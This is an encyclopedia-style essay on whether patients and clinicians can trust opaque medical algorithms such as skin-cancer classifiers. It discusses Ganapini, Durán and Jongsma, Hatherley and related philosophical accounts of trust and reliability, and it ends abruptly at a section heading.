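# Should patients trust clinicians rather than opaque medical algorithms, and can AI strengthen trust in clinicians?

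## The question and the argument behind it

Trust in medical AI is a topic in medical ethics and the theory of knowledge that concerns when physicians and patients have good reason to rely on medical software, and how its use affects patients' trust in their physicians. Suppose, for example, that a patient has a mole that has changed shape. His physician photographs it through a magnifying lens, and an algorithm trained on thousands of labelled skin images classifies it as melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, without an explanation. The physician has to decide whether to remove the mole, and the patient has to decide whether to agree.

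Durán and Jongsma (2021) discuss an algorithm of this kind in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, published in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*. They note that the physician can often interpret the result, and in many cases even verify it (here, with a biopsy), but cannot explain how the algorithm arrived at it.

### Black boxes and their uses

A black-box algorithm is one whose steps from input to output no person can follow closely enough to check, a condition called opacity. According to Durán and Jongsma, if someone halted the program while it was analysing a picture of a mole, nobody could reconstruct how it reached that point, describe its current state, or predict what it would do next. Human memory holds too little, and human calculation is too slow and prone to error. A company may also keep its code secret, but that is a separate problem, because even the designers of a black-box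 algorithm cannot follow its steps.

Transparency, in this literature, means methods that let people interpret some of an algorithm's inner workings. Typically, a second program links features of the image, such as the mole's size, shape and colour, to the first program's label and displays the link as a heatmap or a decision tree. Durán and Jongsma think transparency helps but does not remove opacity, because nobody can survey the second program either.

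What happens to an algorithm's output also matters. Decision support software informs a clinician, who then decides, while an autonomous system's output takes effect without a clinician reviewing the case. *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), guidance from NICE, the body that evaluates treatments and devices for the NHS in England, covers two products that show the difference. Moleanalyzer pro is decision support because it supplies extra information for a decision on whether to take a biopsy. DERM, from the London company Skin Analytics, can be decision support or an autonomous system, depending on how it labels a lesion. It sorts each lesion into one of seven types, choosing the more serious type if the lesion has features of more than one. If the label is cancer or pre-cancer, an NHS dermatologist reviews the case remotely and decides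 what to do. If the label is benign, the service can discharge the patient from the urgent pathway with the result and some safety advice, without a clinician needing to look at the image.

Autonomous use has moved past the pilot stage. Stanciuc reported in *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (October 2026) that DERM was going live in all 18 NHS trusts in England's South East region, adding 9 million people to the population it covers.

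Relying on a person or thing means acting on the expectation that they will do what is needed, as when somebody relies on an alarm clock. Most of the accounts surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* define trust as reliance plus something more, such as an expectation of goodwill. This is why people can feel betrayed by someone they trusted but only disappointed by a broken clock.

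### Ganapini's argument

In October 2021, seven months after the paper appeared, Marianna Ganapini summarised it for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a non-profit where she was faculty director. Her summary, *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Ganapini, 2021), has the same title as the paper. Most of it restates the paper, and the last part adds an argument of her own.

She starts from the word "trust", which she calls loaded. On her definition, to trust a source about some question is to be ready to do one or both of two things:

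- believe the source's answer, which she calls doxastic trust;
- treat that answer as sufficient reason for a particular decision, for instance a diagnosis, which she calls pragmatic trust.

The two terms are hers, and she acknowledges that Durán and Jongsma do not use them. She inserted "doxastically" in square brackets in one of her quotations from their paper. The adjective "doxastic", from the Greek for belief, is older than her use of it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* lists doxastic against non-doxastic accounts among the ongoing disputes about what trust is.

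In the mole example, if the physician comes to believe that the mole is a melanoma because the algorithm labelled it so, she trusts the algorithm doxastically. She trusts it pragmatically only if she would book the operation on the label alone. If she weighs the label together with her own examination, the patient's history and a biopsy, she does not trust it pragmatically in Ganapini's sense, however much the label sways her. The definition also allows pragmatic trust without belief. For example, a physician might start a treatment in response to an alarm she only half believes, because waiting would be worse.

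This definition doesn't require goodwill or commitment, so it applies to a thermometer about as well as to a doctor. That makes it convenient for comparing algorithms with clinicians on equal terms, but it omits what most philosophers use to distinguish trust from reliance.

With these terms Ganapini recasts the paper's question as one about when a physician may pragmatically trust a black-box algorithm. She does not number her steps, but the argument that follows has five:

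1. Given what is at stake in medicine, an opaque output is rarely a sufficient reason for a clinical decision.
2. Clinicians supply the experience, reliability and commitment that patients need if they are to trust a diagnosis or a decision, so patients should trust clinicians and not algorithms.
3. Clinicians may form beliefs from an algorithm's output, but they should not base decisions on that output alone.
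4. Clinicians who rely on robust, ethical and helpful AI become more trustworthy themselves, and people see them as more skilful, experienced and reliable.
5. Good AI will therefore probably lead people to trust human experts more and rely on them more.

This leads her to ask under what conditions an AI system promotes trust between humans. She calls such a system "trust-conducive". The term is best kept for AI whose use gives people better grounds to trust the experts who use it, since software could also raise trust without improving those grounds.

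For the first step, Ganapini offers two possible reasons. The standard of evidence may rise with the stakes, so that a physician can have enough evidence to believe something but not enough to act on it. Or reliability may be only one part of what makes an algorithm trustworthy, and a physician also needs to know, for example, that it is fair. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, a commentary on the paper, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) write, for example, that an algorithm's diagnosis may justify a clinician's belief that a patient has cancer without justifying chemotherapy. They doubt that the line between believing and acting is always so clear, because a diagnostic algorithm can already contain a judgement about what counts as a healthy or normal body.

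Ganapini's case for trusting clinicians rests on three quite different qualities, and she does not say which matters most. An algorithm can also be reliable, and on some measures it may be more reliable than a clinician. Stanciuc cites a 2024 white paper by Edge Health, written for an NHS England programme, in which dermatologists seeing patients face to face were right 98.9% of the time when they ruled out melanoma. DERM was right 99.8% of the time at a similar rate of disease. (Both figures are high partly because most referred lesions are harmless. NICE puts confirmed cancers at 6% of urgent referrals.) If Ganapini's case depends on clinicians' reliability, it is an empirical claim that better software could overturn, one task at a time. Commitment belongs with the "something more" that her definition of trust left out, and an algorithm does not acquire it by scoring better.

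Her rule against deciding on an output alone also has to be reconciled with current hospital practice. When DERM labels a mole benign and the hospital discharges the patient without a clinician's review, the hospital is treating the output as sufficient reason for a decision, which is pragmatic trust by her definition. Her word "rarely" allows exceptions, and ruling out cancer in a group where most people do not have it is plausibly one. For this use, NICE requires the company to collect further evidence over three years, services to monitor DERM's performance, and a healthcare professional to review cases in people with black or brown skin, for whom the evidence is limited. NICE last reviewed the guidance in March 2026 and left those recommendations unchanged.

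### Being better and looking better

The fourth step contains most of what is new in the argument, and it combines two claims. Ganapini writes that doctors who rely on trustworthy AI will "be and be perceived as" more skilful, experienced and reliable. The first claim is that these doctors will actually be better, which researchers could test by comparing the diagnoses of clinicians working with and without the software. The second is that patients will see them as better. Researchers could test this by asking patients to rate physicians who do and do not use AI, as psychologists have since done. Success on one test would not predict success on the other, and Ganapini offers no data for either claim.

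There are reasons to doubt each half. Relying on software might well make a physician more accurate, but it is less clear how it would make her more experienced, and it could make her less so. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Response to our reviewers*, tell physicians to stay aware of their own declining skills and to guard against overreliance. As for perception, a patient who learns that his physician consulted an algorithm might conclude that she is thorough, or that she was unsure.

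In practice, AI might make physicians better while patients come to think less of them, in which case patients would withhold trust that their physicians deserve. Or AI might make physicians look impressive while their judgement stays the same or gets worse. Patients would then trust them more, but the extra trust would not be warranted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates two senses of "warranted" trust. Trust is well-grounded if the person trusted is trustworthy, and justified if the one who trusts has, for instance, good evidence for it. Better clinicians would make patients' trust well-grounded more often, but for it to be justified as well, patients need evidence of the improvement. The phrase "be and be perceived as" does not require the perception to rest on such evidence, so patients could be right about their physician only by luck.

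The conclusion that people will rely on experts more needs one further assumption, that there is an expert in the room. HealthDay's *EADV* (2026), a report from a dermatology congress, describes a study in which two hospital sites managed 8,391 patients through an autonomous skin-cancer pathway. The hospitals discharged 31% of patients at one site and 25% at the other on the software's result, without a clinician's review. For those patients the software stood in for the dermatologist, and whatever trust they felt had no dermatologist to settle on. Consent to autonomous decisions ran at 86%, which shows that most people will accept such a pathway when offered it, though agreeing to a quick answer is not the same as trusting it. (This is a conference study, partly funded by a cosmetics brand.)

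More reliance on humans would not always support Ganapini's argument either. The lay members of NICE's committee worried that people told by an AI alone that they did not have cancer might disbelieve it and go back to their GP. They would then be relying more on human experts because they distrusted the software.

### Where the paper stops

Durán and Jongsma mainly defend believing what black-box algorithms produce, against critics who hold that nobody should accept a medical result without an explanation. They rely on computational reliabilism, the view that belief in an output is justified when the algorithm is a reliable process, even if it is opaque. But they add that justified belief is "necessary but not sufficient" for acting. They therefore support the part of Ganapini's argument on which clinicians may form beliefs from algorithms but may not decide on those beliefs alone.

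But the limit applies to transparent algorithms too. Durán and Jongsma say that clinicians must interpret findings and put them in context whether the method of analysis was "opaque or not". With a fully transparent skin algorithm, the physician would still have to decide what to do for the patient. On the paper's account, transparency would not lift the limit, though readers could easily suppose otherwise from Ganapini's wording, which ties the warning to "blackbox algorithms".

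The slogan that patients should trust doctors and not algorithms is Ganapini's. Durán and Jongsma make the weaker claim that it is unlikely and undesirable that algorithms will replace physicians "altogether", although they also insist on keeping humans in the loop. They do not say that AI will make patients trust their doctors more. Their closest remark is that a few qualitative studies suggest patients accept and trust medical AI partly because physicians stay involved. Evidence that clinicians lend credibility to software does not support Ganapini's argument that software lends credibility to clinicians.

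The paper is more cautious than the summary about whether AI makes clinicians better. Durán and Jongsma write that black-box algorithms can contribute to better care when physicians have the training to use them and work with data scientists. In their reply to commentators, they say a physician should at least understand the input data and its quality, and be able to judge whether an output is reasonable.

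### From algorithm to clinician to patient

Ganapini's argument connects the algorithm to the patient through the clinician. This connection is supposed to give the man with the mole well-founded trust in his physician, so a good deal depends on what such trust involves and whether software could earn it directly. The physician first needs grounds for believing the label "melanoma" when she cannot see how the algorithm produced it. She then needs grounds for operating, which depend on the risks of surgery and what the patient wants. If she judges the mole harmless but the algorithm, which has the better record, labels it melanoma, she has to choose between them, and somebody has to answer for the result if the choice was wrong. A physician who merely passed the label along would leave her patient trusting the algorithm indirectly. If she does more than that, the patient still has to be able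 to tell, and knowing that she used an algorithm may raise or lower his confidence in her.

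## What trust in a clinician involves and whether software can earn it

Ganapini's definition of trust left out what separates it from reliance. Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, illustrates the difference with two cases. Stan, a burglar, has watched Jane leave her house at 9am and return at 7pm every Monday for a month, and he is relying on her to do the same next Monday, when he plans to break in. Brendan has a painful chronic illness, and his GP, Dr Smith, has looked after him for 15 years. When the pain gets much worse, he books an appointment, confident that she can help. Both men rely on somebody, but it would be odd to say that Stan trusts Jane to go out.

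### What trust adds to reliance

Hatherley draws on four accounts of what Stan's attitude lacks. The philosopher Annette Baier holds that trusting people means relying on their goodwill towards you. Relying on their habits, their fear, or motives that have nothing to do with you is not enough, and Stan is relying on a habit. Karen Jones describes trust as optimism about the other person's goodwill and a confident expectation that she will be moved by the thought that you are counting on her. On this account, Brendan expects his dependence on Dr Smith to be part of the reason she tries hard.

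Russell Hardin's account of trust does not require goodwill. He holds that I trust you when I believe that you take my interests into account because they are mine, so that your interests "encapsulate" mine. A doctor could meet this condition without special warmth, for example because she wants to keep the relationship going. Hardin adds that he would not trust a programmed automaton in the usual sense, even one designed to discover and serve his interests, although he might rely on it heavily.

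Philip Nickel and Krist Vaesen distinguish trust from reliance by the kind of expectation involved rather than the motive. Relying on someone means predicting what she will do, while trusting her means judging that she ought to do it. If Jane stays in bed with a cold next Monday, Stan's prediction will be wrong, but she won't have wronged him, whereas if Dr Smith dismisses Brendan's pain, she fails to do something she owed him.

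These accounts can lead to different conclusions about real clinicians. A surgeon might dislike a patient but operate on him with great care because it is her duty. Nickel and Vaesen's account allows him to trust her, but it is doubtful whether Baier's does, since her care may not come from goodwill towards him. Patients often meet a surgeon shortly before an operation and do not know how she feels about them, so professional obligation seems a better basis for trust in a hospital than personal goodwill. Katherine Hawley's account, which Buhr, Onder and colleagues (2025) describe in *Trust and Artificial Intelligence in the Doctor-Patient Relationship*, allows for trust based on professional obligation because it ties trust to commitments, which a person can take on simply by taking on a role.

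### Hatherley's case against trusting software

From these accounts Hatherley argues that software cannot earn trust, and that its spread threatens the relationship between patients and doctors. His argument runs as follows:

1. Trust depends on the other party's having the right motives towards you, or on their having an obligation to you and deserving blame if they fail to meet it.
2. Software has no motives, and it makes no sense to blame it.
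3. People can therefore rely on software but cannot trust it, just as they can rely on the sun to rise.
4. If software outperforms clinicians at central medical tasks, clinicians will have to defer to it, and their authority will pass to the software.
5. Patients will then rely on software in matters where they used to trust a doctor, and their relationships in medicine will become shallower.

Hatherley presents the opening premise as common to all familiar accounts of trust, but Buhr and colleagues note that theories which treat trust as an assessment of risk do not separate it from reliance. The burglar case shows that some reliance is not trust, but it doesn't show why, because Stan differs from Brendan in several ways. Jane doesn't know that Stan exists, he intends to harm her, and she has never agreed to do anything for him. A patient who relies on software that his hospital chose for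 his benefit doesn't closely resemble either man.

The claim that software has no motives is harder to dispute. Some philosophers have proposed weaker notions of trust for machines, such as Mariarosaria Taddeo's "e-trust", which rests on how often a system has succeeded at similar tasks. Buhr and colleagues reply that a good record explains only why a system is reliable. That seems right, because Jane has gone out every Monday so far, which gives Stan a good record to go on too.

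If software misses a cancer and the patient dies, Hatherley expects people to blame the designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital. This suggests that patients could trust those people and institutions instead of the software. The Council of Europe's *Emergent challenges in the doctor-patient relationship* describes the moral obligations of medicine as spreading from practitioners to web portals, device makers and others. Hatherley's argument covers only trust between individuals, so it leaves open whether a patient could trust a hospital to choose its software carefully and monitor how it performs.

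The weakest part of Hatherley's argument is the step from better software to poorer relationships. He concedes that software used as a tool, like a stethoscope, would hardly affect trust, because patients would still be trusting the judgement of the doctor who interprets it. His worry applies if software takes over the judgement itself. To show that this might happen, he cites a review which found that deep-learning systems matched clinicians at some diagnostic tasks. He also warns that only 14 of the 31,587 articles the reviewers' search returned compared the two on the same test data. Since then, DERM has discharged patients without a clinician's review, which shows that software can displace clinicians' judgement, as he feared, for at least one task.

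Even so, a doctor can give up authority over a question without losing her patient's trust. Patients don't trust a GP any less because she accepts a laboratory's potassium reading without argument. Brendan trusts Dr Smith to listen to him, take his pain seriously and keep trying if the first drug fails, and she could do all of this while using software to choose the dose. Hatherley's conclusion becomes more plausible as software takes over more tasks. If it settled the diagnosis, prognosis and treatment, a doctor might have little left to do except pass on the results. The Council of Europe's *Concluding remarks* on the subject similarly suggest that AI may have little effect on care where it only complements clinicians' expertise. They suggest that the effect is harder to predict where AI replaces that expertise, and that clinicians might even spend more time face to face with patients.

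Hatherley thinks the loss of trust would matter partly because patients who trust their doctors are more willing to seek care, disclose sensitive facts and keep to a treatment. He does not consider whether patients would do the same with software they merely relied on.

### Thinner kinds of trust

Andrea Ferrario, Michele Loi and Eleonora Viganò replied to Hatherley in the same journal with *Trust does not need to be human* (2021). On their account, as Hanhart and Zohar summarise it in *When the Algorithm Speaks First* (2026), trusting a medical algorithm means relying on it while doing less to monitor and control the things that make it reliable. Suppose the physician compares an algorithm's labels with biopsy results for a year, finds few discrepancies, and stops comparing. She now trusts the algorithm in this sense, which doesn't require it to have goodwill.

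People do rely on machines in this way, but the definition also fits the burglar. If Stan is so sure of Jane's routine after a month that he stops watching her house, he is relying on her while monitoring her less. Ferrario and colleagues could answer that they are defining trust in algorithms, not in people, but then they have described a different attitude from the one Hatherley says software cannot earn.

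Hanhart and Zohar accept the definition and warn that if trust means relaxing the checks, a course that teaches clinicians to trust an algorithm's output teaches them to stop checking it. They describe automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when it is wrong, as the point at which monitored reliance becomes trust. In their view, people should trust the developers, regulators and hospitals behind an algorithm, who can keep or break commitments, but merely rely on its output for a given patient, and only to the degree that they have validated it. This is sensible advice for a clinician facing a doubtful result, but it may ask too much as a general rule. Nobody tests a thermometer before every use, and it can be reasonable to relax your own checks when someone else is still checking.

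Nickel, who helped to develop the account of trust as a judgement about what someone ought to do, has proposed another definition for medical AI, in which trusting it means giving it discretion to settle some question. A hospital that lets DERM discharge patients with benign moles has given it discretion over that decision. If the hospital also keeps auditing the results, as NICE asks, it has not relaxed its monitoring, so it trusts DERM on Nickel's account but not on Ferrario's.

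Starke, Gille and colleagues (2025) report in *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* that a panel of 18 experts agreed on a definition much like Nickel's. The panel met in Lausanne in 2022, worked through five examples in writing, and concluded that trusting AI in health care centres on giving it discretionary power over a specific task. This agreement is less impressive than it sounds because the organisers recruited people already working on trust in AI, including Ferrario, and Starke and colleagues acknowledge that this favoured the view that the concept is useful. The panel had no patients or nurses. It also held that trust exposes people to betrayal. That fits awkwardly with a definition that software can satisfy, because it is hard to see how DERM could betray a patient in the way a company or hospital can.

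None of these definitions requires software to wish anyone well, so Hatherley could accept them all as descriptions of reliance. To that extent, the dispute is about what the word "trust" means. But Ganapini recommends clinicians partly for their commitment to patients, and none of the replies to Hatherley shows that software has it.

### When the clinician cannot check either

Hatherley fears that patients will depend less on their doctors, while Buhr and colleagues expect opaque software to make patients depend on doctors more, perhaps more than doctors can bear. They call it a "reliability gap" when neither the doctor nor the patient can independently verify that a system is reliable. The patient then has to take the doctor's word for it, although the doctor is in no better position to know.

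To see where such gaps arise, they ask whether a doctor can verify a system's results, tell if it holds up across different patients and data, and examine its record. They think she can do all three with software that detects melanoma and highlights the risky areas of skin, and that using it might strengthen her patient's trust by showing that she is competent and keeps up with technology. With software that forecasts the course of Alzheimer's disease, she can judge whether a forecast is plausible but learns only afterwards whether it was right. With a psychotherapy chatbot, she can judge little beyond whether its replies are plausible. The patient may blame her for recommending the chatbot if it fails, or come to prefer it to her if it does very well.

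Buhr and colleagues seem too optimistic about melanoma software. Their example is a transparent system, whereas the algorithm that labelled the man's mole gives no reasons. Even with a transparent system, a doctor sees too few cancers among her own patients to notice a small rise in the number the software misses, since most urgent referrals turn out to be harmless. They also seem too pessimistic about the chatbot, because researchers can test it in clinical trials, as they test psychotherapy. In both cases the useful evidence comes from studies and audits that no doctor could carry out alone, so a patient who trusts his doctor's word about software is also depending on whoever did that work.

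Philosophers who draw on African accounts of trust have a different concern about black-box AI. On these accounts, trust runs in both directions. The patient makes himself vulnerable by disclosing private facts and accepting advice, and the clinician accepts his vulnerability by using her greater knowledge for his good and being open with him. A clinician who cannot explain an algorithm's recommendation loses some of that advantage in knowledge and some of her ability to be open. Suppose software recommends a blood transfusion for a Jehovah's Witness, who asks whether it took account of his faith, and the clinician doesn't know. This is a failure of openness, but she could repair it without following the algorithm's inner steps. She could ask the developers what information the software uses, tell him that religion is not included, and discuss what his faith allows.

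### Clinicians as black boxes

One objection is that clinicians are black boxes too. A dermatologist may recognise a melanoma at a glance without being able to say how, yet her colleagues act on her opinion. Hanhart and Zohar find the sharpest version of this objection in education researchers Margaret Bearman and Rola Ajjawi, who argue that nobody can trace human expertise any better than an algorithm's judgement. Bearman and Ajjawi conclude that students should learn to work with opacity, and that trying to see inside the box is a mistake.

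Hanhart, a retina specialist, and Zohar, who studies how people monitor their own thinking, published their answer in October 2026. They agree that human expertise is opaque, but they see three differences between a colleague and an algorithm:

- A colleague can answer questions about her opinion and can be held to account for it.
- A colleague's errors are mostly scattered, while an algorithm's errors fall on whole groups of patients, in every hospital that uses it.
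- An algorithm earns its credentials across a population, while the clinician owes a decision to one patient.

On questioning, Hanhart and Zohar rely on a study by Sarah Lebovitz and colleagues, who observed radiologists using algorithms in three departments of a teaching hospital. The algorithms' results regularly differed from the radiologists' own judgments. In one department, the radiologists investigated these differences because they had chest CT scans and could scroll through neighbouring slices, change the contrast and look at earlier scans. In the other two, they either accepted or dismissed the output without scrutiny. A single X-ray of a hand, for example, gave them almost nothing to examine. The study only partly supports Hanhart and Zohar, because it shows that radiologists can investigate the output of an algorithm that cannot answer questions if they have other evidence to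 compare it with.

A well-known example of the claim about groups is software from the company Optum, which American hospitals used to manage the care of more than 200 million patients. It used the cost of patients' health care to measure how much care they needed, so it gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally sick white patients. Hanhart and Zohar's other example, the Epic Sepsis Model, fits less well. It missed 67% of patients with sepsis in an outside evaluation, which shows that it performed badly overall, not that it failed a particular group.

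Doctors who learned from the same textbooks, or who share a prejudice, can make the same mistakes about the same patients, and an algorithm trained on their labels may learn those mistakes. But a faulty algorithm can spread an error more widely than a doctor can, because it repeats the error everywhere it is used. In principle, this makes the error easier to find and correct. However, Hanhart and Zohar point out that these models stop learning once regulators clear them. A doctor who overrules a model corrects only one decision, and the fault remains unless somebody has set up a way to report it.

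Hanhart and Zohar write that an algorithm's strong results across a population entail nothing about whether it has classified this patient correctly. They are right that the results cannot guarantee a correct classification, but the results can still give a reason to believe it. Doctors prescribe drugs on the strength of trials in other people, and a surgeon's success rate also describes her previous patients. It is more defensible to argue that a clinician may notice when a patient is unusual, while an algorithm can give a high confidence score for a kind of case on which nobody has validated it, with no sign of this in the score.

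### Software that gives reasons

A physician can now ask a conversational system why it suspects melanoma, raise an objection, and get a revised answer. Buhr and colleagues write that AI systems "cannot be argued with", but that description fits a chatbot, one of their own examples, less well than a skin classifier that returns only a label.

How much this helps depends on why she asks. If she wants evidence she can check, a good answer from software may be as useful as one from a colleague. The software might point out an irregular border she had overlooked, and she can look again. If she wants to know how the software reached its conclusion, the answer is less useful, because a system can produce a plausible justification that does not describe the process behind its output. But people do this too, and a dermatologist who recognises a melanoma at a glance may supply her reasons afterwards.

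Plausible reasons can also make people less careful. *Not someone, but something* (Beger, 2025), an opinion paper, cites a study in which people trusted AI more after it made a mistake, as long as they were given a plausible reason for it. Hanhart and Zohar describe a randomised study in which clinicians' accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw a systematically biased model's output. Image-based explanations recovered none of the loss, even though they visibly highlighted irrelevant features. Because the explanations were images, the study is only indirect evidence about software that gives reasons for its advice in conversation.

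The ability to converse does not make software accountable, however. A chatbot can apologise for missing a melanoma, but it has no licence to lose and no professional reputation to protect. A colleague who gives bad reasons is responsible for them. As software gets better at answering questions, the case for treating clinicians differently will depend less on their ability to explain themselves and more on their accountability for what they do.

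### Which clinicians deserve trust

Hatherley writes that clinicians "can offer" patients a rich kind of trust, but not all of them do. His argument supports trusting trustworthy clinicians, which is narrower than Ganapini's advice to trust clinicians and not algorithms. The accounts of trust suggest how a clinician might fall short. On Hardin's account, it is a problem if a doctor earns more by operating, because her interest may then compete with her patient's. A prejudiced doctor may lack goodwill towards some of her patients. A rushed doctor may have goodwill but no time to act on it. All three doctors still owe their patients careful treatment, and a patient can reasonably feel let down if he doesn't get it, but this obligation does not make it wise to trust them.

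Lack of time also weakens the contrast with software. Hanhart and Zohar observe that examining an unexplained output takes minutes that a busy service may not have. A patient gains little from having a doctor who can question an algorithm if she never does. He may also have few ways to find out what sort of doctor she is. Brendan has 15 years of evidence about Dr Smith, but a patient who sees a different GP at every visit has hardly any. *Trust Over Time*, a 2026 conference abstract, says that trust in medicine has traditionally grown through long contact like Brendan's, and asks how it can last when clinicians delegate part of their reasoning to AI.

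Some patients have good reasons for distrust. Starke and colleagues mention justified distrust of private health systems and of companies such as Optum, and the distrust that marginalised communities feel after worse care and outcomes. If the only available clinician is biased and a well-tested algorithm is not, such a patient may do better to rely on the algorithm, without trusting it, while looking for a better doctor. Often, though, the software will come from the institutions the patient distrusts. The panel recommends that those institutions focus on using AI in a trustworthy way rather than on increasing trust, because marketing could increase trust without making anything more trustworthy.

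## What justifies believing the output of an opaque algorithm

Durán and Jongsma argue that a physician can justify believing an algorithm's label "melanoma" with evidence that its labels are usually right, but not by examining how it reached that label.

### The regress argument

Their argument concerns the transparency methods described earlier, in which a second program explains the first. Call the skin classifier A and the program that explains it, for instance with a heatmap, P. The argument runs as follows:

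1. The physician cannot follow A, so a developer gives her P as a reason to believe A's labels.
2. P gives her such a reason only if its account of A is correct.
3. The display does not show that the account is correct, because P may have ignored variables that A used or grouped cases misleadingly.
4. She cannot check by following P's steps, because P is as opaque as A.
5. She therefore needs a reason to believe P, and a further program built to explain P would raise the same problem.

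Durán and Jongsma conclude that transparency only moves the problem from the opaque algorithm to the program that explains it. *Putting explainable AI in context* takes up this argument and warns that users end up relying on one machine-learning system to explain another, when both may be open to doubt. Sagona, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI-assisted health systems and AI's trust in humans*, add that the explaining program is usually simpler and less accurate than the original algorithm, which it can only approximate.

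The argument does show that a heatmap is not evidence of its own accuracy. But it assumes that the physician could check P only by following its steps, and the rest of the paper rejects that assumption for A. If a good record can justify belief in an opaque classifier, it can also justify belief in an opaque explainer. Researchers could cover the part of each photograph that P highlights, see whether A changes its label, and repeat this over thousands of images. If P passed, this test would end the regress without a third program. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) similarly defends after-the-fact explanations in science, as long as researchers validate them empirically.

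Mishra (2021), in *Transparent AI*, argues that Durán and Jongsma conflate different kinds of opacity. Machine-learning researchers often describe opacity as a mismatch between optimisation in very many dimensions and human-scale reasoning. If that is the problem, a program that restates A's behaviour in terms people can reason about should reduce it, even if nobody can follow every step. Durán and Jongsma do not address this point in their reply to commentators. They repeat that transparency leads to a regress, and suggest that some of the reservations come from a practice "too deeply rooted in transparency".

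### Models that people can read

The regress argument applies only to models that need a second program, and some do not. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that medicine should use models that people can interpret directly. *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* gives as examples linear equations with a weight for each variable and fairly simple decision trees. A tree for moles might refer every lesion that is wider than 6 millimetres and has an irregular border. The physician can read this rule herself, so the regress argument does not apply.

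Durán and Jongsma also reply to Rudin that restricting medicine to interpretable algorithms might defeat the purpose of having AI. This is persuasive only if interpretable models perform worse, which is disputed. Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, cite recent work in which interpretable or causal models matched the best performance and revealed hidden flaws in black boxes. Whether interpretable models perform worse probably depends on the task, since a short equation seems better suited to a dozen blood results than to the pixels of a photograph. A decision tree with thousands of branches would also be readable only in principle.

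Even a short rule can be wrong. The physician can see that the tree refers wide, irregular moles without knowing how many melanomas are small and regular. To find out, she needs a comparison of the tree's decisions with biopsy results, just as she would for a black box. A readable model avoids the regress, but she still needs evidence that it is reliable.

### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Jongsma's account of justification comes from Durán and Formanek's *Grounds for trust* (2019), which is about computer simulations. That paper adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if it results from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. For algorithms, this means that a person who believes a claim because of a reliable algorithm's output is justified in believing it, even if they cannot follow the algorithm's steps.

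Durán and Formanek add a claim about probability, which they take from Goldman's example of an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good espresso today, it will probably make another tomorrow. If a bad machine makes a good one by luck, tomorrow's is less likely to be good. Let T₁ mean that an algorithm's first set of results is correct and T₂ that the next set is. Let R mean that the algorithm is reliable, and U that it is unreliable and got the first set right by luck. Then:

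Pr(T₂ | T₁ and R) > Pr(T₂ | T₁ and U)

Durán and Jongsma apply this to "dose-AI", an imagined black box that calculates chemotherapy doses for different cancers. If dose-AI and an unreliable program both give the correct dose for Monday's patient, the inequality implies that dose-AI is more likely than the other program to be right about Tuesday's. Durán and Jongsma conclude that medical staff are justified in believing dose-AI's dose is correct.

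The inequality is too weak to support that conclusion on its own. It would hold if dose-AI were right 60% of the time and the other program 20%, and nobody should believe a chemotherapy dose on those odds. Durán and Jongsma also say that a reliable algorithm gives trustworthy results "most of the time", but this could mean anything above half. The medical use must determine how accurate the algorithm needs to be and how serious different errors are. If a program was right in 999 cases out of 1,000 but gave ten times the correct dose in the other, many oncologists would refuse to call it reliable despite its excellent success rate.

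It is also unclear how much the physician has to know. On Goldman's theory, a person's belief can be justified even if she has no idea that the process that produced it is reliable. Suppose one physician has read the studies of a reliable classifier and another chose it because it was free. On this theory, both are justified in believing its output, which seems too generous to the second physician. Durán and Formanek are stricter, and say that a researcher who thinks a testing procedure is reliable must be able to give reasons for thinking so.

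This requirement creates a chain, because belief in an output depends on the algorithm's reliability, researchers establish that reliability with tests, and the tests depend on further methods such as mathematics. Durán and Formanek admit in a footnote that they cannot say where the chain ends. Yet Durán and Jongsma's reply surprisingly presents computational reliabilism as free of the regress that affects transparency. It would be fairer to say that reliabilism has a less damaging regress. Tests of a skin classifier lead to things that people can examine in other ways, such as tissue under a microscope, whereas explaining each program with another leads only to more opaque software.

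### Four kinds of evidence

Durán and Formanek list four reliability indicators, which are kinds of evidence from outside an algorithm's inner workings. They were thinking of simulations, which mostly implement known equations, whereas a skin classifier learns from labelled images. Durán and Jongsma accept that some indicators need adjusting for medical AI.

Verification and validation come first on the list. Verification compares a program's answers with known solutions, and validation compares them with real-world measurements. No equation gives the correct label for a mole, so verifying a classifier mostly means checking that the software runs as specified, for example that a photograph gets the same label on the hospital's computers as on the developer's. Validation matters much more, and for that the developer would have to measure the classifier's accuracy against biopsies and show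 that this accuracy holds for the patients and cameras of the service that will use it and is good enough for the intended purpose.

Robustness analysis tests whether a result depends on a quirk of one model. Durán and Formanek describe two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one that represented individual people and one that divided the population into areas linked by travel. The simulations agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, which is a reason to believe the timing, but the one based on areas had 5% to 10% more of the population infected. The developers of a skin classifier could train several models with different structures and compare their labels. But if all the models were trained on the same photographs, mostly of pale skin, they might agree because they made the same mistakes.

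Dermatologists contribute expert knowledge when they label the training images, choose the categories and judge which outputs are plausible. Durán and Formanek call such knowledge a rather weak source of reliability by itself because it can be idiosyncratic. Durán and Jongsma, however, are most interested in this indicator because medicine depends so heavily on experts. Relying on expert judgment is awkward if hospitals want the algorithm to catch what dermatologists miss, because dermatologists may judge it unreliable when it correctly disagrees with them.

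Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments, shows how difficult it is to judge whether an algorithm is reliable. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, reports that in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched the local clinicians' best judgement. He takes this as a sign that an algorithm can be reliable in one place and not in another. That may be right, but disagreement alone doesn't show whether Watson or the clinicians were wrong. Finding out would require comparing patients' outcomes.

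The remaining indicator is a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations. Durán and Formanek mainly mean the record of the techniques used to build software. Durán's example of failure is Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose poorly tested software gave patients radiation overdoses. A hospital buying a skin classifier would also want the record of the product itself, including how many cancers it had missed and how those misses were discovered.

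### A widely used product that performed badly

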